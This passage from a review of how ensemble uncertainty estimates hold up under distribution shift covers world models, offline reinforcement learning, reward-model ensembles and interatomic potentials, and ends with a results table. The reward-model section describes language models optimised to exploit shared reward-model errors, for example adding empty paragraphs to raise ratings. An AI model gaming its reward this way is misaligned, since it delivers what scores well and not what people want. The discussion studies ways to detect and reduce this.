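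The comparison between the two kinds of model is limited because it uses two different versions of the running task and relies on plots of a few example rollouts. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor behaviour as an observation rather than a definitive finding, although they saw similar patterns in all four tasks and both versions of the model. Their decoder also reconstructs body positions imperfectly, which adds some error to every measurement, but the observation-corrected rollouts are accurate, which suggests that this error is not the main problem.

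The ensemble also determined which starting states counted as unfamiliar, so a state that was new to the model could have been classed as familiar if all five networks agreed on it. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement can fade after it has correctly flagged an unfamiliar state, but doesn't measure how often it fails to flag one.

Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models learn to compress images, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix the problem. They have not yet tested this explanation or characterised the attractor mathematically. Their results concern recurrent state-space models, so other image-based models may behave differently.

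### Agreement where there are no data

Disagreement between ensemble members can also fail as a measure of uncertainty on a single prediction. In *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, Hoang and Ngo (2020) fitted ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 small networks with different starting weights to a few points from a one-dimensional system. In every case, the members made nearly the same predictions in the region without data.

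They then sampled the same numbers of networks from an approximate Bayesian posterior using *stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which adds noise to training so that the weights keep moving among plausible values instead of settling on one. The sampled networks made clearly different predictions in the unknown region.

Adding members to an ensemble does not help if they all extrapolate in the same way. Here every member was trained on the same data, and the penalty on large weights had probably removed the differences between their starting weights. In the sine-curve test by Chua and colleagues, where each member had its own resampled dataset, ensemble members tended to disagree away from the data. Whether an ensemble signals uncertainty there therefore depends on details of its design and training that a safety proof does not include.

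The Bayesian networks' predictions varied more in the toy study, but the comparison did not measure how often they enclosed the true value, so it does not show that their spread was the right size. Sampling can also fail in practice. On a long task with a simulated hopping robot, the standard version of the Bayesian method was unstable, which Hoang and Ngo attribute to sampling that had not converged.

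The control experiments suggest a modest practical benefit from the Bayesian method. Agents first learned to move forwards, then kept the same model while learning to move backwards, which took them to states with little data. On a simulated snake, the Bayesian method learned slightly faster than the ensemble method. On a four-legged robot, the two did about equally well. Each result is an average over only three random seeds.

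### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that can act in the real system will eventually discover some of its model's errors. In *offline reinforcement learning*, however, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of recordings. Any policy that differs from the recorded behaviour causes an input shift, and the agent gets no new data to reveal or correct the model's errors.

Many offline methods therefore train the policy inside a learned model on a reduced reward:

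reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

In theory, the penalty should depend on the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the real dynamics, but practical methods such as MACURA substitute an ensemble's estimate. Some methods use the largest variance any member predicts, which estimates process noise. Others use disagreement between the members' means.

Cong Lu and colleagues compared these penalties in 2022, along with the number of networks, the length of the rollouts and the weight λ. An automatic search found settings that were very different from those researchers had chosen by hand and led to much better policies. The result shows that uncertainty penalties can be useful, but also that their size has no fixed relation to the model's error. If it did, the theory would determine λ and there would be little to search for. Searching also requires a way to evaluate settings,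 and an agent restricted to previously recorded data cannot try its policies in the real system.

In 2024, Anya Sims and colleagues questioned whether the penalties work for the reason people give. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, existing offline methods failed completely, even though this change should make the problem easier.

The failure comes from the short rollouts that these methods use to limit model error. The agent's critic learns the value of each state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state. If rollouts last five steps, some states appear only at the end, so the critic uses their estimated values but never updates them. Sims and colleagues call these states *edge-of-reach*.

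If the critic's estimate at such a state is 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate for the state before it becomes 9.9 too high, and the one before that about 9.8 too high. The policy learns to head for the most overestimated state it can reach, and no later data correct the mistake.

With a learned model, ensemble disagreement tends to be high at the edge of reach, because states there are usually far from the recordings. The uncertainty penalty then discourages the policy from going there. With the true dynamics, there is no model uncertainty to penalize, so the policy pursues the overestimated values. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods succeeded mainly by addressing this overestimation rather than model error. Their method uses disagreement between several critics to keep value estimates low at the edge of reach, and it does not fail when the model improves.

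Given this finding, a policy's success on a benchmark does not show that disagreement measured the model's error, because the penalty may have helped for another reason. In this experiment, the agent failed even though the mean assumption held exactly.

### When an optimiser selects the inputs

Training language models provides another test of disagreement under optimisation. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. This creates the same problem as planning inside a dynamics model, because the optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates.

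Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in 2023. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement and treated its ratings as the answers' true quality, which they compared with the ensemble's ratings. They combined the ensemble's ratings in two cautious ways, either taking the lowest rating or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

Suppose three reward models rate one answer at 7, 7 and 7 and another at 10, 9 and 3. The second answer has the higher average (7.3 against 7), but both cautious rules choose the first if the penalty on disagreement is large enough.

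When the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest rating, these rules almost eliminated the loss of true quality from excessive optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. When reinforcement learning adjusted the language model, they always reduced this loss, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it altogether. The benefits remained with a quarter of the preference labels reversed to imitate human error.

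The experiment uses a larger model in place of human judgement, so it tests only how well the ensemble handles errors that the larger model does not share. If both are biased toward long answers, for example, the experiment counts that bias as good judgement.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in the same year. Reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar answers gave very different ratings once optimisation had changed the answers, so their disagreement was still informative. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in the later stage. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated the problem.

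In several cases, all the reward models in the ensemble rewarded the same undesirable pattern. Suppose every model adds one point for each extra paragraph, even when the paragraph contains nothing useful. The average and the lowest rating then both rise by one point per paragraph, while disagreement stays the same. An optimiser can keep adding paragraphs without incurring a penalty.

The ensemble members share an error, as the straight lines fitted to x² do, and here an optimiser searches for the places where that error is largest. Pretraining the members separately reduces the error they share, which makes their disagreement more informative. It can't remove errors that come from the preference data, because all the members learn from the same judgements.

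### Where uncertainty estimates held up

Some uncertainty estimates remained useful under shift. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* reports that, on shifted tabular data, declining to answer the most uncertain cases worked about as well as on familiar data. This only requires the estimates to rank cases correctly, so it is consistent with the small increases in ensemble disagreement on the paper's three classification datasets. A small increase can still rank the worst cases as the most uncertain if it occurs on those cases.

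*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports success in a harder case. An interatomic potential is a formula that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Researchers fit it to quantum-mechanical calculations, which have almost no random noise, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the formula's limited flexibility. An ordinary ensemble would miss most of this error because its members share it.

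The paper instead uses an ensemble in which each member fits one training point exactly and the others as closely as that allows. When straight lines are fitted to x², the member for the point at x = 1 is the line 0.5 + 0.5x. It predicts the true value of 1 there, whereas the best overall line predicts 1/3. The members' predictions at x = 1 range from roughly −0.1 to 1. This range does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, because no single line can fit every point.

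In tests on material properties not explicitly in the potential's training data, the ensemble reproduced the distribution of errors extremely well. It also identified individual predictions with unusually large uncertainty. The method addresses the bias that the usual measures of epistemic uncertainty omit and that the mean assumption rules out by definition.

The method relies on the training errors being representative of the new ones. In the example, the true value at x = 2 is 4, but none of the lines predicts more than 1.5. The method can therefore show that a model is too simple within the range of its data, but not how the system behaves beyond that range. Its nearly noiseless setting also differs from a robot's, where a model forced through every recorded point would fit the process noise too.

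The table below lists the main results by the assumption they relate to. "Total uncertainty" means that a study tested the noise estimate and the mean together.

| Study | Shift | Assumption tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Distorted photographs, altered advert records | Calibration of total uncertainty | Ensembles did best on photographs but no better than one network on adverts |
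| Gustafsson and colleagues | New ranges, places and hospitals in images | Total uncertainty | 90% intervals covered as little as 55–70% on some real images |
| *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* | Soft and hard shifts in engineering data | Total uncertainty | Coverage eroded, then collapsed |
| *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* | Patients from another database | Conformal coverage | 21–25% coverage against a 90% target |
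| *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* | Transfer between video datasets | Correction by density ratio | Worked fully in one direction, not at all in the other |
| *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* | Shifted tables of data | Disagreement rises on unfamiliar data | Rose on three datasets, but total uncertainty fell on two |
| Berger and colleagues | Unfamiliar starts and long imagined rollouts | Low disagreement implies an accurate mean | Disagreement fell while error stayed high |
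| Frauenknecht and colleagues | States away from a pendulum's recorded path | Low disagreement implies an accurate model | Error and disagreement generally rose together |
| Hoang and Ngo | Region without data | Disagreement rises on unfamiliar data | Up to 20 ensemble members agreed, while sampled Bayesian networks did not |
| Lu and colleagues | New policies, fixed dataset | Uncertainty estimates can stand in for model error | Useful penalties, but only with careful tuning |
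| Sims and colleagues | New policies, fixed dataset | Better dynamics lead to better policies | Existing methods failed with the true dynamics |
| Coste and colleagues | Answers optimised for high ratings | Disagreement reveals overrated answers | Large improvement, judged by another reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Answers optimised for high ratings | Disagreement reveals overrated answers | Improvement, but shared errors remained |
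| *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* | Material properties not explicitly in the training data | Uncertainty includes the model's bias | The ensemble matched the distribution of errors |
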